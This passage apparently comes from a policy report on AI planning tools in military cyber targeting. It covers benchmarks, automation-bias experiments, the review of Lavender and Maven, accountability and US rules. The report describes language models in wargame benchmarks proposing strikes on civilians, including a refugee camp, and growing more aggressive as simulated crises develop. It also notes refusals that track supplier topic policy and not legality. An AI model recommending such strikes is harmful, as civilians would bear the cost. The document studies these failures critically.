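| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Civilian strikes depended much more on the choice of model than on the region. LLaMA's average is small compared with the maximum of 252 actions in a simulation, but even an occasional proposal to bomb a refugee camp would be unacceptable from a planning officer.

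Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, averaged from three real incidents. These values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This suggests that a model that seems restrained at first may become less so as a crisis develops, which a single-question test would not detect.

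The benchmark has several limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. A menu with so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices for comparison. The casualty values ignore details such as the time of day. The menu included cyber operations, but the analysis left them out. The benchmark is better evidence about targeting civilians than about proportionality. Whether a strike on a dual-use railway station is proportionate depends on what it achieves, which the scores don't measure.

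*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study using stronger models, tested nine models on 136 scenarios built from conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model recommended a course of action and was scored on how often its recommendations complied with the legal constraints in the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92 per cent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5 per cent. Three small models that could run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 per cent. Compressing these small models to run faster made them much worse, with one falling from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

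Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning their protected status, while the leading models tended to make subtler mistakes, such as errors in weighing harm against advantage. The best models seem to have become fairly good at avoiding obvious violations by early 2026, when the tests took place, and newer models may do better.

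The proportionality scores warrant more caution. Three military law experts turned the proportionality rule into a checklist, and three language models used it to mark the answers. All three were also among the nine models being tested. The checklist limits how much a marker can favour its own answers, but it also means that a high score shows agreement with the checklist, including any debatable choices the experts made about what counts as excessive.

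Staff should also be careful about treating a model's refusal as a legal warning. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but complied with the law less often. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario with similar violence set in the former Soviet Union. A refusal may therefore reflect the supplier's policy on sensitive topics rather than the legality of the plan.

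There is reasonable evidence for using a strong language model as an extra check that flags suspicious plans for a lawyer, but no good evidence for treating unflagged plans as cleared. A model can recognise the word "hospital" in a plan, but it can't flag harm to a civilian service if nobody has recorded that the service depends on the target.

### Deciding what is excessive

The main objection to a software verdict is that civilian harm and military advantage share no scale. Late grain deliveries and hours of delay to an army have different units, and no exchange rate between them exists in the law. Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, acknowledges this difficulty but proposes a formula that needs such a rate. The formula multiplies each possible harm by its probability and adds up the results to give the collateral damage, *CD*. It does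 the same for the possible gains to give the military advantage, *MA*. An operation is proportional if

*MA* ≥ α × *CD*

and disproportional if *CD* > β × *MA*, where α and β are thresholds that somebody has to choose.

Suppose the staff score the delay to the reserves at 100 and give it a 0.6 chance, so *MA* is 60. They expect 40 late deliveries, and both thresholds are 1. If each late delivery counts as one point, *CD* is 40 and the operation is proportional. If each counts as two, *CD* is 80 and the operation is disproportional. The forecast is the same in both cases, and only the value someone assigned to a late delivery differs.

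The thresholds can also leave some cases unclassified. If α is 1, β is 2, *MA* is 60 and *CD* is 80, the advantage is too small for the operation to be proportional, but the damage is too small for it to be disproportional. In a simulation of 1,000 invented cases, the model classified 630 as proportional and 370 as disproportional. Those figures depend on the simulation's cases and thresholds and are not evidence that the verdicts were right.

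A related objection is that "excessive" calls for a commander's judgement. The value of a 36-hour delay depends on what the coalition will do with it, which the commander understands better than the people who wrote the rules. Military lawyers also disagree about what "excessive" means. Maathuis and colleagues cite interpretations that include "unreasonable", "clearly unreasonable" and "shock to the conscience". An operation could be unreasonable without shocking anyone's conscience, so a programmer who picks one reading takes a side in that disagreement.

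Supporters of structured assessment can reasonably reply that commanders already have to compare harm with advantage, whether or not the two share a scale, and that a commander who says only "not excessive" gives critics little to examine. If the staff write down that a late delivery counts as two points, a lawyer can ask why. Maathuis also reports the argument that AI could make these decisions more transparent and more consistent from one commander to another. Three of the four experts who tested the fuzzy model rated it useful, and the group thought it helped to structure the decision.

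The argument about exposing assumptions is persuasive, but it is a better reason for showing the estimates and the reasons behind them than for having the software give a verdict. A commander can see that the operation would delay 40 deliveries, and that the map of dependencies is three weeks old, without the software labelling the operation proportional.

Consistency is a more doubtful benefit, because software can consistently apply a bad rule. In the drone case, experienced officers split three to one, and a commander who saw only "disproportional" would not know that the case was close. The minority view was defensible, since the drone might have killed the president and much of the audience if left alone.

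Software can check for some kinds of inconsistency without an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage. Suppose the commander rejected an operation last week that would have delayed 20 deliveries and held up the reserves for 48 hours. Today's operation would delay 40 deliveries and hold up the reserves for only 36 hours, so it is worse on both counts. If the commander approved it, a program could flag the inconsistency and prompt for an explanation. There may be a good reason, because a 36-hour delay during the crossing could be worth more than a 48-hour delay a week earlier, but the commander would have to put it on record.

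Woodcock and Dorsey warn that a tool can shape the judgement it is supposed to inform. If a harm estimate shows late deliveries but has no field for people's fear of going hungry, the commander is likely to weigh the deliveries and overlook the fear. Labels can also affect the judgement, since "Medium" sounds more acceptable than "40 bakeries without flour". A paper form can have the same effects, but software can spread one designer's choices to every headquarters that uses it.

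This weakens the common defence that a proportionality tool is harmless because it only advises. Drinkall distinguishes systems that improve a commander's view of the battlefield from those that propose actions, which "reshapes the decision space". A tool that gives a proportionality verdict is closer to the second kind, because it offers a conclusion as well as information. Whether commanders would resist a verdict they thought was wrong depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence.

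None of these studies measured whether commanders make better proportionality decisions with software than without it. Researchers could give officers the same cases, show the software's output to half of them, and ask everyone to explain their decisions. Lawyers who didn't know which officers had seen the output could judge the explanations. If all the officers who saw "disproportional" in the drone case chose that answer, the software would have made them more consistent, but the lawyers would still have to read the explanations to find out whether anyone had considered the people in the hall.

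## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

Armed forces often answer worries about planning software by pointing to the person who approves its output, as Army Cyber Command does when it says its work has a human in the loop. The value of this safeguard depends on how often that person notices a wrong recommendation and stops it. Researchers have studied this with soldiers and civilians, and journalists have described how officers reviewed AI-selected targets in Gaza. This evidence concerns aircraft, gunmen and air strikes, so its general findings are more likely to apply to cyber planning than its specific figures.

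### What a real check needs

Suppose the ranking tool in the river crossing recommends a server that the enemy army gave up last week and that a clinic now rents. The target folder contains the same mistake, so the reviewing officer needs time to look beyond the summary, information that did not come through the tool, and the competence to interpret it. The officer then needs the authority to refuse the target, and must not be punished for delaying the crossing.

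Reviewers would not discover the clinic by spending an extra hour with the folder, and an expert who found it might not save it if they could only record a concern. A command can monitor these conditions by recording how long each review takes, which outside sources reviewers open and how often they reject a recommendation. If reviewers approve 800 recommendations in a row, the command should find out whether the tool is remarkably good or the review isn't working.

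Automation bias can undermine a review that seems adequate. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alert. An officer commits the first kind by approving the clinic's server as a target despite a contrary report, and the second by never asking about civilian users because no warning appeared. Errors of omission are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to disagree with.

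Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or option one sees. An officer who sees a score of 7.2 beside a server may lower it to 6.9 after finding a serious problem, but might have given it a 5 without seeing the first score. Talbert (2026) gives an extreme case of a shortlist narrowing a decision in *The Triage Trap*. The software highlights a single building when the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, so the commander can reject the building but has nothing to compare it with.

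In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral deskilling", the worry that people who hand over difficult judgements gradually lose the ability to make them. Technical skill could fade in the same way if analysts stopped tracing the owners of servers by hand. They also describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible for a decision because they share it with a machine or with the superiors who authorised it. An analyst may pass a doubtful server because the commander will see it later, and the commander may then approve it because an analyst has already checked it.

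### What the experiments measured

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

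People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge.

These percentages include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would give 2.5, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking random advice. Those who got every practice aircraft right later changed their answers after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Skill at the task seems to make people less dependent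 on advice.

Senior officers say they are wary of AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic-level decisions. Each officer rated nine randomly assembled descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, full autonomy lowered the average rating by 0.09 compared with some human control. Maximum precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision. The highest level of civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust by 0.31.

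Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer uncritically to machines. The survey supports that argument for what officers say, but it did not test whether they catch errors, because it gave them no recommendations to check. It covered ground-based, airborne and space technologies, and Lushenko acknowledges that it could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who sincerely reports distrusting AI could still approve a recommendation without reading it after reviewing dozens of others that night.

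Kahn and colleagues measured behaviour, although with cadets. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. These estimates adjust for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.

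The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and treats this as algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of automated advice. The figure for cadets is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which a cadet already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with AI advice in total, close to the 516 that the paper counts.

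Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of an AI targeting system. The participants were more reluctant to authorise a strike if the software, and not a human intelligence officer, had supplied the information, and this gap was larger when they expected high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on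 Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

This is the strongest evidence against the assumption that soldiers accept whatever an AI system recommends. But reluctance to approve recommendations does not mean that reviewers can identify the wrong ones. A reviewer who rejected one recommendation in five at random would look averse to AI, yet would still approve 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and reject 20 per cent of the sound ones.

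Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short video clips and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly. With so small a sample, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the cadets knew that the labels could be wrong. They could also see whether the person held a rifle or a camera. A cyber planner can't look at a server and see who uses it, so a wrong label might influence the planner much more.

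| Study | Participants | Cyber task? | Could it show whether people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | General public | No | Partly; its main measure mixes good and bad changes |
| Lushenko | Senior officers | No | No; it measured stated trust |
| Kahn and colleagues | Officer cadets and public | No | Yes, for aircraft recognition |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel | No | Not from the approval gap alone |
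| Dobos and colleagues | Officer cadets | No | Yes, when people can see the target |

### Lavender, Gospel and Maven

The best-known account of poor human review concerns Lavender, the Israeli scoring system. In a report excerpted by Longreads (2024), Yuval Abraham quotes a source who called the human role a "rubber stamp". The source typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male, even though the system was known, according to the report, to err in about 10 per cent of cases. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites the Guardian's report that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets.

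If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly identified, and checking their sex would have caught few of the mistakes. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day could get through the list in about a day at 20 seconds per name, or in about six months at an hour per name.

Israel's military disputes this picture. It told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. In the Post's report, as reprinted by NZ Herald, an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation. JUSTICE describes a procedure in which a trained analyst identifies each target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post, think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected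 the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

Requiring a signature does not settle the dispute, because an officer can sign after 20 seconds or after a day. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made an important decision before the review, when they chose how certain an identification had to be. Lowering that threshold puts more names on the list, and the extra names are more likely to be wrong. Reviewers then face more errors and have less time to check each name.

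*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the reported checks of under a minute to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Training might reduce the bias, but it would do little for an analyst who is exhausted or has a quota to meet. RUSI reports that Gospel, another Israeli system, adds to the pressure by generating targets much faster than human analysts can, combining material such as drone footage and intercepted communications.

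The public figures for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, cover speed and staffing. They don't show how often Maven was wrong or how carefully anyone checked it. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues report that, with only 20 people, American units using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. That reduction leaves far fewer people who might notice an odd coordinate.

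In the experiments, participants resisted AI advice, while the reports from Gaza describe officers who barely examined it. Both could be accurate, because the participants had no target quota, had no superior waiting for an answer, and knew researchers were studying them. Kahn and colleagues also point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, errors can follow even when no individual has automation bias.

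A cyber staff with 340 candidates and nine days faces similar pressure from the volume of work. Its reviewers may have hours instead of seconds, and they probably know more about software than most soldiers do. But they depend more on data they can't see for themselves, and the tool may have processed all of it. It is reasonable to expect shallow review when the queue is long, but neither the cadets' 8.3 per cent nor Lavender's reported 10 per cent can be used to estimate how a cyber staff or its software would perform.

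### Why a better tool can let through more mistakes

The number of errors that get past reviewers is

errors passed = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. The values in this table are invented.

| Recommendations | Share wrong | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Errors passed |
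|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 | 25% | 30 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The tool in the second row has half the error rate of the one in the first, but it makes four times as many recommendations, so twice as many errors get through. To keep the number that get through at 10, reviewers would have to catch 75 per cent of the errors. With 100 working hours, they could spend 30 minutes on each of 200 recommendations but only seven and a half minutes on each of 800. The third row shows what happens if the shorter review time halves the share of errors they catch.

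When reviewers catch half the errors, the better tool still lowers the risk for each recommendation from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. If the force would have pursued 800 targets anyway, it should prefer that tool. The tool causes the increase in errors only if the force pursues more targets because the software found them. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and Shereshevsky worries that the extra capacity will weaken restraint. Even perfect review would not prevent that, because every target could be lawful.

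Greater accuracy may also make reviewers less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. False alarms could also discourage reviewers from refusing recommendations. Suppose they catch half the errors but wrongly refuse 10 per cent of sound recommendations. Then 10 of their 28 refusals are justified with the first tool, but only 20 of 96 with the second. A commander who hears that about four in five refusals were mistaken may press the reviewers to refuse less often.

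### Remedies and what they can fix

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and American air defence, and concludes that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. The five remedies discussed here address different causes of failure, and no published experiment on cyber planning has tested any of them.

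Reviewers can state their own judgement before they see the software's. This should reduce anchoring, and it leaves a record of any disagreement. Participants in both aircraft experiments worked this way, so the 8.3 per cent for cadets already includes any benefit from it. Showing the software's recommendation first might produce a worse result, but neither experiment compared the two orders. Staff could not rank all 340 candidates by hand first, but an officer could pick five and then investigate any of them that the software had ranked low.

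A display can show the message server beside the booking server, with the age of the evidence and the uncertainty in each estimate. The cadets responded to an uninformative testing label, which is a reason to be careful with general assurances like "high confidence".

Supervisors can seed the queue with recommendations they know to be wrong, such as a server whose address now belongs to someone else, and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the only one of these remedies that directly measures how well the review works. If reviewers catch 10 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 50 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The seeded errors must resemble real ones, and the system must prevent anyone from acting on them. It is safer to start with exercises. JUSTICE recommends simulations that teach commanders to evaluate a system's behaviour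 and recognise anomalies, and reports that Israel's military uses them along with procedures that encourage critical use.

A second reviewer helps most when the two work independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of catching any given error, the number of errors that pass in the 800-recommendation example falls from 20 to 10. But if half the errors are obvious from the target folder and the other half are invisible in it, a second person reading the same folder catches nothing new, and 20 still pass. Giving that person a different source, such as recent traffic data that the tool did not use, would be better. Two reviewers who consult the same language model may not be independent either, since research described by Defense One (2026) found that wide use of such models can make people's thinking more alike.

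Limiting tempo gives reviewers more time. If the staff accepted only 200 recommendations from the more accurate tool, reviewers would have 30 minutes for each, and only five errors would pass if they still caught half. Such limits are hard to keep in wartime. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared targets and starts demanding more. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), thinks that time restrictions and requirements to engage critically with the output may reduce the risks but are unlikely to be enough. Greipl also argues that people tend to miss errors that match their own assumptions. An officer who expects the enemy to use rented servers may mistake the clinic's server for one of them, whether the review lasts seven minutes or 30.

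### Do explanations help?

The best military evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Black Box Warfare*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion to the software and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of its recommendations. Shereshevsky says that more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between strikes recommended by the software and those recommended by human officers. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes the added information as three points of source data for each strike.

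Greater willingness to approve recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. If explanations raised approval of right and wrong recommendations equally, reviewers would let more errors through. The important test is whether explanations widen the gap between the approval rates for right and wrong recommendations. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a review of earlier research, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make people verify the output themselves.

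The content of an explanation probably matters more than its presence. An officer can investigate a specific claim such as "This server is busiest before dawn, when troop trains load", and may realize that a bakery's server could be busy then too. "The model judges this server to be military on the basis of multiple indicators" gives the officer nothing to check. A language model can also write a plausible reason that had no part in producing the ranking, so a link to the underlying report is more useful than a well-written paragraph.

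### How unaided staffs compare

Errors that pass human review are not enough to condemn an AI tool, because planners made serious mistakes long before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More trust in the system would have saved the passengers. A tool that compared new satellite images with old files might also have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

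Some evidence suggests that software can outperform planners. Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026) reports the Air Force's claim that AI tools produced plans faster and with fewer errors than experienced officers in a series of wargame-like trials. The Air Force was describing its own programme, and the trials concerned battle management, not cyber targets. A person and a tool together also may not do better than either alone. Lushenko cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the best humans or AI working alone.

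A fair comparison would use trained cyber planners and a network built for the exercise, so that the organisers would know what each server did and who depended on it. The organisers would randomly assign teams to plan without AI, with AI, or with AI and remedies such as an independent second reviewer. They would also run the software alone. Every team would have the same deadline and access to the same raw intelligence, some of it out of date.

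The organisers would count wrongly approved targets, wrongly refused ones and safer alternatives that nobody examined. They would need to report totals as well as percentages, and let the teams using the software handle as many recommendations as they would in a real campaign. If those teams approved fewer wrong targets in total and missed fewer safer alternatives, there would be a strong case for using the software, even if their reviewers caught only half of its mistakes.

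## Who is accountable when a recommendation is wrong, and what safeguards exist?

Suppose the coalition disables the booking server for 36 hours and the river crossing succeeds. The server's storage also holds a hospital's drug allergy records, which its doctors consult about 30 times a day. The doctors have to prescribe without them until the server comes back, and two patients die of allergic reactions.

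The staff's dependency-mapping tool had shown the link to the hospital until a week before planning began. Then the supplier sent an update that hid any link with fewer than 50 queries a day, to make the map easier to read. The release notes described the change, but they went to the procurement office, and nobody retested the tool. The analyst had access to a report that named the hospital as a customer of the storage company, but the software had ranked the report so low that nobody opened it. The legal adviser and the commander both read a target folder that listed no medical users, and the commander approved the operation.

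### Criminal liability and command responsibility

A court would probably not convict any of these people of a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a crime only if the person who launches it knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. This commander knew of no danger to the hospital. Even a commander who expected two deaths might not meet that test, given how much the delay would help the crossing. Failing to take feasible precautions violates Article 57, but the Rome Statute does not make it a crime in itself.

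The missing link may also have affected which rules the staff thought applied. On the narrow view, an outage is an attack only if planners can reasonably expect death, injury or physical damage. The map showed no hospital, so the staff expected none of these and may have applied only the duty of constant care.

Military discipline has a lower threshold. American military law, for example, can punish negligent dereliction of duty.

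| Who | Likely position on these facts | What would make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | No war crime; possible discipline for a careless approval | Knew that the harm would be clearly excessive |
| Analyst | Possible discipline if procedure required opening the report | Read the report and left the hospital out |
| Legal adviser | Possible professional criticism for not asking what the map omitted | Knew that the operation was unlawful and helped it through |
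| Developer | No war crime; possible dispute over the contract | Concealed the new setting from the military |
| State | Possible duty to compensate | An office knew of the setting and did nothing |

The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A program's error is not a crime, so the doctrine does not apply unless a subordinate committed one.

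### What the state and the supplier might owe

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. International law attributes the actions of armed forces to their state, and a claimant must prove a breach but usually not anyone's intent. The coalition member whose staff ran the operation would reply that its planners did everything feasible with the information they had. But its procurement office had the release notes, and a claimant could argue that a state has not done everything feasible if it files warnings where its planners never see them. The patients' families would probably depend on their own government to press the claim.

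Suing the supplier would be hard, at least in the United States. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The release notes would help the supplier show that it disclosed those dangers.

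### Blaming people for faults they could not see

*Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (Devitt, 2022), a book chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI, sets out when someone deserves moral blame. Their faulty action must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it, and they must have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone who acted on bad information is not to blame unless their own actions kept them from learning more.

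By that standard, the commander looks mostly blameless. But Devitt also counts negligence as a fault, meaning a failure to consider probable harmful consequences. A commander who never asks what is missing from a map can be negligent without trying to stay ignorant. Devitt cites Miller's argument that a responsible commander must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limitations. For planning software, this would mean that somebody should have told the commander about the 50-query setting.

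Armed forces often blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to judge. Devitt adds "cooked" apples, decent people whose institution has put them in a position where they cannot make good decisions. Devitt predicts that society will punish these operators because it wants somebody to answer for the harm, while the people who built and deployed the system face little scrutiny. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Other operators may detach themselves from the work or suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having taken part in something they think was wrong.

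Devitt gives reasons to expect this but doesn't count how often it happens. The chapter also assumes that a military organisation can itself bear moral responsibility, which some philosophers reject because an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. Even if they are right, a command could still owe its officers tools whose limits they can find out.

Devitt's chapter also draws on Neta Crawford's distinction between genuine accidents and systemic collateral damage, which comes from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. The hospital deaths look like an accident if one examines only this operation. But if six headquarters use the same tool with the same setting, it will keep leaving the same kind of hospital off their maps, and disciplining one analyst will not correct this.

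### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. The argument assumes that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. A system that learns from data can behave in ways its developers did not foresee, and its users can't see why it produced a particular output. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine. It may therefore be unfair to hold anyone responsible for some harms, even though a person would have been to blame if people had done the same work.

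Officials usually say that the human who approves a recommendation remains responsible. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. This position is stronger for decision support than for an autonomous weapon, because a person decides before anything happens. Holding officers responsible also gives them a reason to question recommendations, which they might stop doing if they could blame the tool.

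But the reply conflates several meanings of responsibility. Devitt lists five from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI: what caused the event, who is morally answerable, who is legally liable, whose duty it was to act, and how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The Pentagon can order the commander to take on the duty, but that order doesn't give the commander the knowledge that would make blame fair.

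In the hospital case, responsibility can be traced to specific people. Someone chose 50 queries as the setting, someone sent the release notes to the wrong office, and someone decided that an update did not need a test. Each could have done better, though none could see the whole problem. A responsibility gap is harder to rule out when no reasonable test would have allowed the model's developers to predict the omission. Even then, a person decided to rely on the model for finding hospitals, and investigators can ask what evidence supported that decision. For advisory tools, responsibility is therefore more likely to be spread across several people than absent, but the practical effect is the same if nobody can reconstruct who did what.

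### Why cyber cases are harder to investigate

The strike on the school in Minab visibly destroyed a building, but after a cyber operation the hospital's staff may think their records system simply broke down. Even if they suspect an operation, the server is working again by then, and the enemy's investigators may not know which country to accuse. The investigators have the evidence of harm and the coalition has the planning file, but neither side has much reason to share what it has.

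Forces also study how traceable their tools are. The US Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) has a new instruction on testing cyber weapons, *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), which lists "attribution" among the things to test and defines it as the potential to identify a capability's source, purpose and originator. A commander has legitimate reasons to want that information, but a tool that hides its origin well also makes an outside inquiry less likely to succeed.

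An investigator also has to consider deception. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could lose access to allied bases after such incidents. If an enemy had deliberately hidden the hospital's link, the investigator would draw quite different conclusions about the staff from the same missing entry on the map.

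### The record an investigator would need

Most of the useful evidence exists only on the coalition's side and disappears unless the software saves it at the time.

| What to save | What it could establish in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Data used, with dates | The report naming the hospital was available before the approval |
| Model version and settings | The update had introduced the 50-query limit |
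| Options shown, and those dropped | Whether the commander ever saw the message server |
| Warnings | Whether the tool gave any, and who dismissed them |
| Edits | Whether the software or a person left the hospital out of the folder |
| Reasons for approval | The commander relied on the absence of medical users |

With the old version and the original data, investigators could run the map again, see the hospital on it, and conclude that the update caused the omission. They could then check every other operation that used the updated version. A version number alone would not be enough if the supplier had deleted the old model. For a language model, the staff should save the output as well as the input, since the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

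A commander's reasons for judging the expected harm acceptable are most useful if the commander writes them before the operation. Two sentences in the commander's own words would be better evidence than a page that an AI assistant drafted and the commander signed.

For agents, the audit file also needs to record how much of the decision-making a person had fixed at launch. Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, call this "goal-specification granularity". "Make this server unavailable from 02:00 on Tuesday" fixes nearly everything, while "delay the trains" leaves the choice of target to the agent. They found that existing technical tools for AI governance neither log nor report this property. An audit file could therefore list thousands of an agent's actions without showing which decisions a human had made.

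The American instruction requires organisations to keep test plans, results and waivers in a repository, and authorised people can request them for external review. These records would help show whether anyone had tested the mapping tool. But the requirement covers testing, so it does not by itself preserve a record of what the commander saw on the screen.

### American rules, and what they leave out

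The best-known American policy on military autonomy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, an official said that, to their knowledge, the 2012 original had also excluded cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

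The 2023 version of the directive, the last known to be in force, excludes cyber capabilities, and it is unclear whether that has changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to drop the cyber exclusion. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still carried the 2023 version in August, and nothing public confirms a replacement since then.

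The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal. That wording would allow a person to set limits beforehand without approving any individual action. The directive also excludes cyber agents, so an assurance based on it can't cover them.

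Gallego asked how the update would prevent mistakes from "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems", and requested an answer by 26 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill, but committee approval does not make them law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

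CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This could bring targeting software under the directive, but the directive still wouldn't cover cyber planners unless the Pentagon also removed their exclusion.

The testing instruction, in force since 15 July 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers code that uses decision logic, including AI, to cause an attack effect. It also covers "platforms", which include the hardware and software staff use to plan cyber attacks. A planning tool built into such a platform should therefore be tested for performance, reliability, misuse and more than a dozen other matters.

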